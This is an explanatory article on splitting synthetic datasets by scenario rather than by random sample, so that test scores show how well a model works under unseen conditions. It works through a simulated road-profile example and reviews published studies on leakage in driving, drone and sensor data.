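# Splitting synthetic datasets by scenario to test generalisation to unseen conditions

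## What a split of a synthetic dataset tests

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them to bring the model's outputs close to the correct answers on a set of examples. A low error on those examples is weak evidence that the model will work on others, since a flexible enough model can reproduce the answers without capturing any pattern that holds elsewhere. Developers therefore keep part of the data out of training and measure the error on that part. Their choice of which part to keep out determines what the error means. This choice matters a great deal for synthetic data, because a simulator, program or language model produces many examples from a fairly small number of underlying settings.

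### Training, validation and test sets

Developers commonly divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as which architecture to keep or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to score the finished model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development, because a score that has guided a choice is part of the learning procedure.

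Generalisation is performance on cases outside the training set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) separates the training error, a statistic computed on the training set, from the generalisation error, an expectation over the whole distribution behind the data. For a model f, an input X with correct answer Y, and a loss L that measures how far a prediction is off, the generalisation error is

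R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ],

where the average runs over all the pairs (X, Y) that the distribution can produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute this directly, so the average loss over n test examples serves as an estimate. The usual justification is an assumption: training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, or IID (independent and identically distributed). For a bounded loss and a test set that nobody has used before, the estimate is then off by an amount of order 1/√n at worst, with high probability, a result that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, takes from Hoeffding's inequality. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, gives the reason less formally. If the test data come from the same distribution, every correlation present in training reappears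 in the test with the same characteristics.

The assumption is that examples are identically distributed, meaning the same process produces each of them, and independent, meaning that knowing one gives no extra help in predicting another. Examples in synthetic datasets are often identically distributed but not independent.

### From scenarios to samples

The generator is the program that produces the data, such as a physics simulator, a script or a language model. Its user first draws the parameters of a scenario, which is one setting of the conditions, such as a road profile, a city layout or a question template. The generator then runs under that setting and produces a long recording, a set of images or a batch of filled-in questions. Finally, the user cuts this output into samples, the individual rows, windows, images or conversations that go into the model. One scenario can yield thousands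 of samples with almost no extra effort, so synthetic datasets tend to have many samples and few scenarios. Samples from separately drawn scenarios are independent of each other, but samples from the same scenario are not, because they share its parameters.

The running example is a small illustrative dataset. The same simulated car drives over 25 road profiles, each 1 km long, at a steady 20 metres per second. Each drive lasts 50 seconds and gives 50 one-second windows, so the dataset has 1,250 windows. Each window holds the vertical acceleration of the car's body, from which the model has to predict the tyre load (the vertical force between tyre and road) during the same second. The road profile is the scenario, and the user draws its roughness at random from five standard classes, A to E.

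Real studies use simulators of this kind. The simplest is the quarter-car model, which has one wheel, a quarter of the body's mass above it, and a spring and damper in between. In *Scenario-driven optimization of passive vehicle suspensions*, Ribeiro and Cunha (2026) use body acceleration and tyre–road contact force as their model's outputs, so each run gives both the input and the correct answer. There are also public datasets, such as *Benchmark vehicle suspension data based on ISO 8608 road profiles* (2025), which contains body and tyre displacements for road classes A to E.

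### How ISO 8608 defines a class of road

The classes come from ISO 8608, a standard in which ISO (2016), the International Organization for Standardization, set out how to report measured road profiles. The classification sits in an informative annex, and a further annex gives guidance on using the statistics for simulation. Simulators run the description in reverse, from statistics to a profile. The formula they use is

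G_d(n) = G_d(n0) (n/n0)^-2, with n0 = 0.1 per metre.

Here n is the spatial frequency, the reciprocal of the wavelength, so n0 corresponds to undulations 10 m long. G_d(n) is the power spectral density of the road's height, which is the mean-square height variation per unit of spatial frequency. Because the exponent is -2, the density at a wavelength of 1 m is a hundredth of the density at 10 m.

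The density G_d(n0) alone determines a road's class. In Ribeiro and Cunha's table, it is 16 × 10^-6 cubic metres for class A (airport runways and superhighways), 64 × 10^-6 for class B and 256 × 10^-6 for class C (unpaved roads and damaged pavements). It rises fourfold with each class up to H, and each fourfold rise doubles the height of the bumps. For a light car at 40 metres per second, Ribeiro and Cunha found that the standard deviation of the tyre's contact force was 15% of the static load on a class B road, 30% on class C and 53% on class D, where the tyre repeatedly left the ground.

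The formula sets the amplitude of each wavelength but not the position of its crests. The simulator builds a profile by adding sine waves, one for each narrow frequency band of width Δn. *Reconstructing Road Roughness Profiles Using ANNs and Dynamic Vehicle Accelerations* (2024) gives wave i the amplitude √(2 G_d(n_i) Δn) and a random phase between 0 and 2π. With bands 0.01 cycles per metre wide, every simulated class C road has a 10 m wave with an amplitude of about 2.3 mm and a 1 m wave with an amplitude of about 0.23 mm.

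Drawing new phases produces another class C road. Both roads have the same spectrum and the same typical height variation, about 15 mm over the range of wavelengths that Ribeiro and Cunha simulate. But a point 400 m along may be a crest on one and a dip on the other, and the height of the first road at that point doesn't help predict the height of the second. Ribeiro and Cunha call such profiles "statistically equivalent". They say the vehicle responds slightly differently to each, and recommend repeating an analysis over several.

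### Two splits of the same 1,250 windows

Suppose the developer wants four fifths of the data for training and one fifth for testing, and leaves the validation set aside for now.

A random sample split assigns each window to the training or test set at random, regardless of which road it comes from. Each road then has about 40 windows in the training set and 10 in the test set. The chance that any of the 25 roads is missing from the test set is below one in 3,000.

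A scenario split assigns each road, with all its windows, to either the training set or the test set. Twenty roads go to training and the other five to testing. The 50 windows of a road form a group, the general term for samples that must stay together in a split.

| | Random sample split | Scenario split |
|---|---|---|
| Training windows | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test windows | 250 | 250 |
| Roads with windows in training | 25 | 20 |
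| Roads with windows in the test set | 25 | 5 |
| Roads on both sides | 25 | 0 |
| What is new in the test set | the window | the road and the window |

The window counts are identical, so readers cannot tell which experiment was run if a report gives only "1,000 training and 250 test samples".

Both designs occur in published work on simulated vehicles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DB-MLP*, trained a network to recognise the road class from body acceleration. They simulated 300 seconds of driving for each of six classes, cut the signals into 1,800 one-second windows and divided the windows at random, 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. The network classified 98.5% of the test windows correctly, but these windows came from the same roads as the training data, so the figure measures accuracy on roads the network had already seen. If each class has only one road,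 as the description suggests, a scenario split is impossible, because holding out a road would remove its class from training. To measure accuracy on new roads, a developer has to simulate several roads per class before splitting the data.

In *A Hybrid Objective Function for Robustness of Artificial Neural Networks*, Sokolowski, Schröder and colleagues (2020) split a synthetic dataset by road profile. Their network estimates the mass of an occupied car seat from the accelerations of seat and body. They generated 100 road profiles, each with a random class from A to E and random phases, and simulated 100 passengers on every road. They used 80 roads for training and the other 20 for testing. The split withholds only roads, since the masses in both sets are whole kilograms between 50 and 200. The test score is therefore evidence about new roads with passengers in the same weight range, but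 not about heavier passengers.

A developer who has the generator can also simulate new scenarios for the test instead of splitting the dataset. *Reconstructing Road Roughness Profiles* trained on 2,000 random profiles per class and tested on newly generated ones.

### The split fixes the prediction target

The difference between the two designs can be put in one line each. Let Q be the distribution from which the user draws roads, and let R(f | s) be the model's average loss on windows from road s. Then

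error on known roads = the average of R(f | s) over the 25 roads in the dataset,

error on new roads = the expected value of R(f | s) when s is a fresh draw from Q.

The random sample split estimates the error on known roads, and the scenario split estimates the error on new ones. The error on known roads is usually lower. The two splits have different prediction targets, where a prediction target is the set of new cases on which someone wants to know the performance.

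Liu and Rue (2022) argue more generally, in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, that when observations are not IID, "prediction" has no clear meaning until the user says how the new data point arises. In their example of school grades, students are grouped in classes, classes in schools and schools in regions. The task might be to predict the grade of a new student in a class already in the data, or of a new student in a new class, school or region. To encode the choice, they predict each observation i from a dataset that leaves out a group I_i, which contains i and whatever else would be missing in the intended use. In the road example, I_i is one window if the target is a new window on a known road, and all 50 windows of that road if the target is a new road. They consider leaving out single observations from dependent data closer to interpolation than to prediction.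 This applies to the random sample split, because most of its test windows lie between training windows on the same kilometre of road.

In cross-validation, different parts of the data take turns as the test set. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, states that the unit left out determines the predictive task. Psychologists, for instance, would usually rather generalise from one person to another than from one trial to the next in the same person. Vehtari adds that a partition that does not match the task can sometimes give the better estimate, if it adds little bias and removes a lot of variance.

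Baygin and colleagues tell developers to decide what will be new at deployment (a record, a patient, a device, a hospital) before choosing the split. That decision also determines how many independent units the data contains. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Counted the same way, the scenario split in the road example has five independent test units, despite its 250 windows.

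One dataset can test generalisation to several kinds of new condition if each has its own split. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a study of whether a language model's internal activations help to reveal wrong answers, defines separate targets for new prompts, new identifiers and new blocks of vocabulary. For new prompts, it keeps the six answers generated from each prompt together. For new identifiers, it links records through identifiers that occur together and keeps each linked cluster whole. Under a rule set in advance, performance on new identifiers counts as impossible to estimate from the data if one cluster holds more than 20% of the records or there are fewer than 25 clusters.

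So the right way to split the 1,250 windows depends on how the load estimator will be used. Engineers at a proving ground with 25 tracks who want to fill in seconds that a faulty sensor missed need the error on known roads. A manufacturer that will sell the estimator with the car needs the error on new roads. Neither figure applies to a car on class G roads, which Ribeiro and Cunha's table describes as rough off-road tracks. A new road from classes A to E is in-distribution because it is drawn from the same Q as the training roads, but a class G road is out-of-distribution and needs its own test set. Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind by changing the vehicle's operating conditions. All their training data came from 36 km/h. Accuracy fell from 98.5% under the training conditions to 96.7% with 480 kg of extra load and 84.4% at 20 km/h.

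The target also determines what counts as leakage, which is information used in training or model selection that would not be available for the cases of interest. At the proving ground, other windows from the same track are available, so training on them is legitimate. For the manufacturer, no windows from a customer's road exist at training time, so any test road with windows in the training set is a leak.

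## Why a random sample split overstates performance on new scenarios

When forty of a road's fifty windows are in the training set, a model can use them to help predict the load in the other ten. For a new road, the model has no training windows from the same road, so the load is harder to predict.

### A model with one scenario effect

To keep the algebra short, let the outcome be one number per window, the peak tyre load during that second. The peak in window j of road s is

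y_sj = μ + u_s + e_sj.

Here μ is the mean peak over all roads the generator can produce. The scenario effect u_s is the amount by which road s raises or lowers the peak in all its windows, so it is positive for a rough road and negative for a smooth one. The noise e_sj differs from window to window. Both terms average zero, and they are independent. The variance of u_s across roads is s_u^2, and the variance of e_sj within a road is s_e^2. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) uses this structure, plus a term for the inputs, as a simple example of correlated data.

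Suppose the acceleration signal is useful only for identifying which road a window comes from, and only when that road is in the training set.

For a known road, the model can then predict the average of that road's m training windows. This average equals μ + u_s plus the mean of m noise terms. The test window also contains μ + u_s, so both cancel in the difference. What remains is the noise in the test window, with variance s_e^2, and the noise in the average, with variance s_e^2/m:

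expected squared error on a known road = s_e^2 (1 + 1/m).

The scenario variance s_u^2 does not appear in this formula, so the score on a random sample split would stay the same even if roads differed ten times as much.

For a new road the model has no average to look up, and the best it can do is predict the mean of all the training windows. With G training roads, this mean equals μ plus the average of G road effects and of Gm noise terms. Only μ cancels, so the new road's own effect counts in full:

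expected squared error on a new road = s_u^2 (1 + 1/G) + s_e^2 (1 + 1/(Gm)).

With illustrative values of s_u^2 = 3 and s_e^2 = 1, the random sample split (G = 25, m ≈ 40) gives an error of 1.025. The scenario split (G = 20, m = 50) gives 3 × 1.05 + 1.001, or about 4.15. Both models train on 1,000 windows, but the error under the scenario split is about four times as large.

Developers often report R^2, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the outcome. A perfect model has an R^2 of 1, and always predicting the true mean gives 0. The variance of the peak load over all roads is 3 + 1 = 4, so R^2 is about 0.74 for the random sample split and about -0.04 for the scenario split. The second value is slightly negative because the mean of 20 roads is not exactly μ. (Software that measures variance within the test set would usually show a lower value still, because five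 roads vary less around their own mean than around μ.)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = s_u^2 / (s_u^2 + s_e^2) = 3/4 = 0.75.

ρ is also the correlation between the peaks in two windows from the same road. As m grows, R^2 on the random sample split approaches ρ, which in this model is the R^2 that a developer can get just by identifying the road.

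### When the model matches a new road to an old one

The figure of 4.15 applies to a model that predicts the overall mean for an unfamiliar road, which many models don't do. Suppose instead that the model always predicts the average of the most similar-looking training road. On the random sample split, this is the correct road, and the error is still 1.025. On a new road, the prediction comes from an unrelated road, so the error contains two independent road effects, one from each road. The expected squared error is 2 × 3 + 1.02 = 7.02, and R^2 is about -0.76.

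A general formula gives the same result. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, derived a criterion for when standard cross-validation suits correlated data under squared error, and Yuval and Rosset extended it to other losses, including the rate of wrong classifications. For squared error, the amount by which cross-validation understates the error is

2 × [Cov(prediction, outcome) in cross-validation - Cov(prediction, outcome) for the new cases].

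In the example, prediction and outcome share u_s when the road is known, so their covariance is s_u^2 = 3, but on a new road it is zero. The understatement is therefore 2 × 3 = 6, which matches the direct calculation apart from the small difference in m.

### Relations that hold on every road

A real load estimator would also learn that large body accelerations go with large tyre loads, which applies to every road. Suppose this relation accounts for two of the three units of variance between roads. The model can capture the remaining unit only by identifying the road. The error on new roads falls to 1.05 + 1.001, or about 2.05, and R^2 rises to 0.49.

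The random sample split still gives 1.025 and 0.74, because the average of a road's training windows contains the whole road effect, whatever its cause. A model that has learned how acceleration relates to load can therefore get the same score as one that has stored 25 road averages. The gap between the random-split score and the score on new roads depends on the scenario variance that remains after the model has used every relation that carries over to new roads. In this version of the example, the intraclass correlation of the remainder is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

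### Neighbouring windows

A model can benefit from a random sample split without having a list of roads. The nearest-neighbour method stores all the training windows and predicts, for each new window, the outcome of the most similar stored one. In the running example, for a test window in the middle of a drive, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains the window just before or just after it.

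These neighbours resemble the test window because each window covers only 20 m of road. Longer undulations span several windows, and the car's body is still moving from one window when it enters the next. The noise in adjacent windows is therefore correlated, contrary to the assumption in the derivation. If that correlation is 0.8, a model that copies the peak load of the adjacent window has an expected squared error of 2 × (1 - 0.8) = 0.4 and an R^2 of 0.9, well above the limit of 0.75 for a model that uses only information about the road.

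Overlapping windows make the training and test samples more alike. Developers often move the window forward by less than its length to get more samples from the same recording. With one-second windows and a step of 0.2 seconds, each window shares 0.8 seconds of data with the next. In *Too Good To Be True*, Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) give an example of three successive windows that share four sensor readings. If the middle window goes into the test set and the other two into training, the developer tests the model on readings it was trained on. The paper adds that windows without overlap can still be nearly identical during a long activity such as walking or standing.

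An early analysis of this effect comes from activity recognition, where a model infers what a person is doing from sensor data. Researchers in the field usually assumed that accuracy on familiar users was an upper bound on performance. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) showed that this assumption fails when the accuracy comes from random cross-validation, because adjacent segments of a recording are not statistically independent. They proposed meta-segmented cross-validation, which groups adjacent windows into longer blocks and then assigns whole blocks to folds (*Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments*, 2021). Under this procedure, performance on two datasets dropped significantly across a variety of feature extraction and classification methods, particularly for prolonged, repetitive activities.

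One person's blocks can still fall on both sides of the split, so this drop isolates the effect of neighbouring windows. The road data could be split in the same way by cutting each drive into five ten-second blocks and splitting by block. Most test windows would then have no immediate neighbour in training, but nearly every road would still be on both sides, so the score would still reflect the road effects.

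### Inputs that identify the scenario

Windows that are far apart in a recording can also share features that identify their source. Baygin and colleagues describe the resulting leakage as the model inadvertently recognising the unit being assessed. In brain recordings, for example, the person's anatomy, the sensors' electrical contact and the device's characteristics stay much the same throughout a session, and a model can associate them with that person's diagnosis.

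Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example in which two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. If the developer splits the records at random, the model can diagnose everyone perfectly, even though walking speed is a poor guide to the disease, because each speed identifies one person. For example, the only person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. If the developer holds out whole people instead, Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%. A nearest-neighbour rule would get all four people wrong, because the closest match to each in walking speed belongs to the other group.

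The road data would acquire a signature of this kind if the developer added the average size of the acceleration over the whole drive to the inputs of each window. This average has the same value in all 50 windows of a drive and a slightly different value on every road, so a model could use it to identify the road, even though it looks like a reasonable measure of roughness.

Removing the input that most obviously identifies a scenario may not stop a random split from overstating performance. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) studied recorded drone flights and noted that adjacent samples from one flight share many conditions, including the reference commands, disturbances, battery condition and motion-capture frame. One network received the drone's absolute position and another only its distance from the commanded path. Both had lower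 average errors on the test flights when a quarter of the training windows came from those same flights. For the network with absolute position, however, the confidence interval on the main pre-registered measure just included zero.

Identifying which scenario a record comes from gets harder as the number of scenarios grows. Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people, with 100 records per person and ten features per record, and trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to tell the two groups apart. When there were few people, increasing the variation between them did not by itself raise the error on a random split, consistent with the absence of s_u^2 from the formula for known roads, but the error on new people rose sharply. With more people, up to 32, the errors rose under both splits and the gap narrowed, which they attribute to the difficulty of telling so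 many people apart. They also measured the true error on ten additional simulated people. The split by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while the random split's estimate was far too low.

### When the gap vanishes

The gap disappears if there is no scenario effect. When s_u^2 = 0, identifying the road does not help, and the expected errors are 1.025 for the road average and 1.001 for the overall mean. At the opposite extreme, every sample in a scenario has the same outcome, as when all of a patient's records carry one diagnosis. Then s_e^2 = 0, ρ = 1, and identifying the scenario is enough for a perfect score.

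The overstatement also nearly disappears if the inputs contain no information about the scenario. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, tested this on simulated data. Their outcome depended on three of five features, plus a mean and a slope specific to each cluster, their word for a scenario. They cross-validated linear models and random forests, splitting the data either by observation or by cluster. When they drew all the features afresh for each observation, the two splits gave almost the same error. Splitting by observation gave a slightly too favourable error with 10 clusters, and there was no notable difference with 50. When they held one feature constant within each cluster, splitting by observation gave considerably lower errors in many settings.

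The slight gap with few clusters has a simple explanation. Suppose a model always predicts the mean of the training windows and makes no attempt to identify the road. On a random sample split, the test road is one of the 25 roads in that mean and pulls it a little towards itself. The expected error is

s_u^2 (1 - 1/G) + s_e^2 (1 + 1/(Gm)) = 2.88 + 1.001 = 3.88.

On the scenario split the same model has an error of 4.15. The difference of 0.27 equals s_u^2 (1/25 + 1/20), so it shrinks as the number of roads grows.

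A random sample split and a scenario split are the same procedure if each scenario supplies only one sample, as Saeb and colleagues note for studies with one record per person. A developer who generates the data can arrange this by simulating 1,250 roads and keeping one window from each.

Standard cross-validation is unbiased, even with correlated samples, when new cases are correlated with the training data in the same way as the test cases are. Yuval and Rosset call it a misconception that correlation alone causes bias. The engineers at the proving ground with 25 tracks have new cases of this kind, so 1.025 is the right figure for them.

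### Why flexible models gain more

The three ways of predicting the peak load have very different gaps:

| Prediction for a test window | Expected error, random sample split | Expected error, scenario split |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all training windows | 3.88 | 4.15 |
| Mean of the window's own road if it is in training, otherwise the mean of all training windows | 1.03 | 4.15 |
| Mean of the training road that looks most similar | 1.03 | 7.02 |

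The first method has only one adjustable number, so it cannot store anything about individual roads. The other two store an average for each road. On a random sample split, the third method appears far better than the first, but it is much worse on new roads.

Most practical models fall between these cases. If the inputs include the drive's average acceleration, a linear model can only relate it to the load by a straight line, and 25 unrelated road effects will not follow a line closely. A decision tree divides an input's range into intervals and makes a separate prediction in each, so it can put every road in its own interval. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little summarises a similar concern, that complex predictors can pick up a confounding relationship between a person's identity and diagnosis.

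In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) used recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness activities. They compared two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and decision trees, with two simpler ones, naive Bayes and the nearest-centroid classifier, which stores one average point per activity. When they held out whole people instead of random windows, the flexible methods' scores fell by about 10% on average, while the simple methods' scores stayed stable. Overlapping windows widened the drop to 16% but did not improve scores on new people, so their apparent benefit under the random split came from data shared between the training and test sets. Nearest neighbours still had the best score on new people.

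More samples per scenario help the flexible methods too. In the derivation, the error on known roads would be 2 with one training window per road, and it is 1.025 with 40. Earlier studies found large gaps in datasets with a few big clusters, and Hornung and colleagues give the same reason for them. The model has more information about each cluster and can fit it better. Synthetic datasets often have a few big clusters as well.

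### Why repeating the random split does not help

A developer who distrusts a single random split may repeat it many times and average the scores. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show what this achieves. They separate the variance of a cross-validation score into sampling variance, which comes from the draw of the dataset, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment of samples to folds. For r independent repetitions,

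variance of the average score = sampling variance + (split noise)/r.

Their theory assumes independent samples, but this step requires only that the developer draws each new split independently for a given dataset. It therefore also applies to windows grouped by road.

Repeating a random sample split and averaging the scores removes only the noise from the choice of split. In the running example, the expected error is 1.025 for one split and for the average of a thousand, while the error on new roads is still about 4.15. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the score from one split with 250 test windows has a standard deviation of about 0.09, which unlimited repetition on the same 1,250 windows would reduce to about 0.04. Baygin and colleagues describe such a result as stable around an invalid target.

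## How large the overstatement is in controlled comparisons

In the worked example, the error on new roads was about four times the error on known roads, but that ratio came from illustrative variances, so measuring the overstatement in practice requires experiments with real models. Comparing a model's scores under the two splits isn't enough, because changing the split alters more than the amount of leakage.

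### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Moving from a random sample split to a scenario split changes the test items. In the road data, the scenario split tests on only five roads. If most of them are class E, the error may rise even for a model that gains nothing from seeing the test roads in training. In *AeroZoo* (2026), a benchmark of simulated air flows, each held-out test set is a whole region of the dataset, such as a family of shapes. The main test sets range from 134 to 1,001 cases and differ even more in difficulty than in size, so the paper advises comparing models only on the same split.

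A scenario split also changes the training set, leaving fewer scenarios and perhaps fewer samples. The validation set can also differ. If it contains windows from the test roads, information about those roads influences when training stops, even if the training set contains no windows from them.

A fair comparison keeps the test items, the validation set and the number of training samples the same. It changes only whether the training set contains relatives of the test items. With the road data, the developer could proceed as follows:

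1. Hold out five roads and use half of their windows, 125 in all, as the test set for both models.
2. Train model A on the 1,000 windows from the other 20 roads.
3. For model B, remove 125 of those 1,000 windows at random and put in the 125 unused windows from the test roads.
4. Decide when to stop training with the same validation windows for both models, taken from a few extra simulated roads.
5. Repeat with other test roads and other random seeds.

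B's training set still covers 25 roads and A's only 20. A developer who has the generator can remove this difference by simulating five more roads and swapping 125 of their windows into A's training set. Any gap between the two models would then come from access to the test roads.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) studies fault detection in machine bearings from recorded signals. It instead keeps the training set, and therefore the model, fixed and changes only the test set. This rules out any effect of different training data, but one test set may be harder than the other for reasons unrelated to leakage.

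Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, kept the test items and training size fixed. Their models predict the efficiency of recorded solar cells from their materials and manufacturing process. Nearly two thirds of the 23,620 cells have the same description as at least one other cell, almost always from the same publication. When Han and Zhou allowed differently described cells from the test cell's publication into training, the mean absolute error fell by 0.215 percentage points of efficiency. When they allowed cells with identical descriptions as well, it fell by 0.601. By itself, shrinking the training set to the size the stricter splits leave raised the error by at most 0.011.

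Switching from a random split to a split by publication alone raised the baseline model's error by 0.74 points, from 2.13 to 2.87. Most of the drop in performance on this dataset therefore appears to come from leakage. But subtracting one error from the other can also give a badly wrong estimate, as it does for the driving data in the next study.

### Planning a car's path on familiar and unfamiliar streets

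NAVSIM is a benchmark for self-driving software, made from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The software, called a planner, receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A short simulation then scores the plan out of 100, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Here, each city is a scenario and each recorded scene is a sample.

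Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split by assigning whole districts to training, validation or testing, which cut this share to 0.2%. The training sets are almost the same size, with 85,109 scenes in the original split and 83,945 in the new one.

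Poh and colleagues trained each of four planners on both splits. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and a laser scanner, while Latent TransFuser and DrivoR use only cameras. The fourth, Ego-MLP, is a baseline that receives the car's own motion and past path but no sensor images, so it cannot recognise a place. The researchers scored each version of a planner on the test set of its own split, as is normal for a benchmark, and also scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version was trained on those scenes, but the original split's training data often included other drives through the same places.

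The table shows the change in score from the original to the geographic training set. The last two columns divide the 7,941 scenes by whether a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 metres of the scene in the same direction.

| Planner | Each version on its own test set | Same 7,941 scenes | Places with a training drive (6,769) | Places without one (1,172) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
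| DiffusionDrive | -2.1 | -6.1 | -6.9 | -0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | -0.3 | -3.8 | -5.0 | +2.8 |
| DrivoR | -1.4 | -3.4 | -4.0 | -0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | +2.3 | -1.5 | -1.6 | -0.8 |

Comparing each version on its own test set hides most of the loss. Latent TransFuser, for example, seems to lose only 0.3 points, but it loses 3.8 on identical scenes. The baseline scores 2.3 points higher on the geographic split although it can't recognise places, so the geographic test set is probably easier. Poh and colleagues attribute the baseline's higher score to the different composition of the two splits. Changing the test set raised every planner's score by 2 to 4 points, about as much as the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

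The geographic training set also has about 50% more scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The baseline's loss of 1.5 points on identical scenes is a rough estimate of the effect of this difference. If the effect were the same for all the planners, the loss from unfamiliar places would be about 2 to 4.5 points.

The last two columns are stronger evidence, because they compare the same pairs of models at two kinds of place. The planners with sensors lose 4 to 7 points where a training drive had passed and almost nothing elsewhere. Latent TransFuser gains 2.8 points elsewhere, but the gain disappears without about ten drives of one vehicle in Singapore. The baseline shows no clear difference between the two kinds of place.

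Most of the loss comes from plans that fail completely. The share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the remaining scenes lost at most 1.4 points on average. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map of their surroundings, and these maps contain direct evidence of memory. When trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive drew the road almost as accurately where no camera could see it (0.65 overlap with the true road) as where one could (0.66). Both planners use sensor data from a single moment, so they can only have learned the hidden part from earlier drives.

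Seeing a place in training raised the score nearly as much as seeing the same scene. The version of DiffusionDrive trained on the original split led by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by 6.9 points on new scenes at places it had seen in training. Removing duplicate scenes but keeping familiar places would therefore leave most of the overstatement in the score.

Poh and colleagues also tested a planner called SparseDrive on nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, using a geographic split taken from earlier work. SparseDrive's map accuracy fell by 59%, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. They report no comparison on identical nuScenes scenes, so differences between the test scenes may account for some of this change.

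### Why holding out Pittsburgh gave opposite results

A few months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for high scores. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from DrivoR's training data, leaving about 80% of it, and tested only in Pittsburgh. The score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other planners, DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 points on Pittsburgh scenes and Latent TransFuser lost 10.6, while both lost less than one point in the other cities. The baseline without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so a lack of training data from the city explains some but not most of the planners' loss there.

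Löwens and colleagues used the second version of NAVSIM. Its first stage gives the planner a recorded scene, and its second stage gives it artificial views of the same surroundings, rendered from positions away from the recording car's path. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. They also ran that first stage, with simpler simulated traffic, and found even larger losses in Pittsburgh, of 19.4 and 15.9 points on the second version's scale.

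That leaves the rendered views, the traffic and the choice of planner as possible explanations. The planner seems the least likely, because DrivoR lost 9.1 points on the geographic split at places in Pittsburgh where a training drive had passed. Rendered views could reduce the benefit of memory, since a remembered path is less useful when the car starts somewhere else, but Poh and colleagues did not test on rendered views and leave the question open. The result from Löwens and colleagues applies to the two-stage score and doesn't show that scores on recorded scenes are free of the effect.

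Their main experiment shows how valuable knowledge of a place can be. They replaced DrivoR's current camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same location. The modified planner, which had no view of current traffic, scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with live cameras and 72.9 with neither live cameras nor stored information.

On Bench2Drive, a fully simulated benchmark, the same replacement cut the score from 61.0 to 34.7. Its routes are longer, and the planner has to respond to other vehicles repeatedly. Löwens and colleagues also ran a scenario split by removing two of the benchmark's towns from training and testing only in those towns. The planner scored 61.2 when trained without the two towns and 61.0 when trained with them, probably because most of the difficulty lies in the traffic rather than in unfamiliar streets.

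### A drone experiment with a negative result

Shulman's study of recorded drone flights used almost exactly the design of models A and B. The data contained 106 usable flights of one small quadrotor, and Shulman set aside 26 for evaluation. Each network had to predict the drone's motion from the same 1,300 starting points in those 26 flights. The clean training set had 16,000 windows from other flights. For the contaminated set, Shulman replaced 4,000 of these with windows from the evaluation flights. Both versions used the same validation windows, from eight flights outside the evaluation set.

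This design replaced an exploratory experiment that had produced a large gap. A review of that experiment found that the two training sets differed in size and that the validation data could include evaluation flights. Shulman then set a new protocol before running it with 20 new random seeds. The main measure was the error in predicted position after one second, for the network that receives the drone's absolute position. Shulman would count the effect as confirmed only if contamination lowered this error by at least 10% and the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lay below zero.

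Contamination lowered the error by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The interval for the difference was -0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, which includes zero, so the preregistered result is negative. The intervals for the same network at half a second and two seconds were entirely below zero, but Shulman had classed these as secondary measures that could not change the main result. Contamination probably helped, but 26 flights are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

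Differences between flights account for 96% of the variance of the average effect, and differences between random seeds for about 1%. Contamination made almost no difference on average in the 12 flights that followed a three-lobed (trefoil) path. It lowered the error by 0.376 metres in the single flight with a test signal for system identification, and that flight accounts for about two fifths of the average effect across all 26.

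This is probably because trefoils are common in the data. Shulman notes that the training and evaluation flights can be repetitions of the same manoeuvre, so a network may perform well on a trefoil without having trained on that particular flight. The experiment therefore measures the added benefit of training on the same flight, beyond what the network gains from similar ones. A split by type of manoeuvre might show a larger gap.

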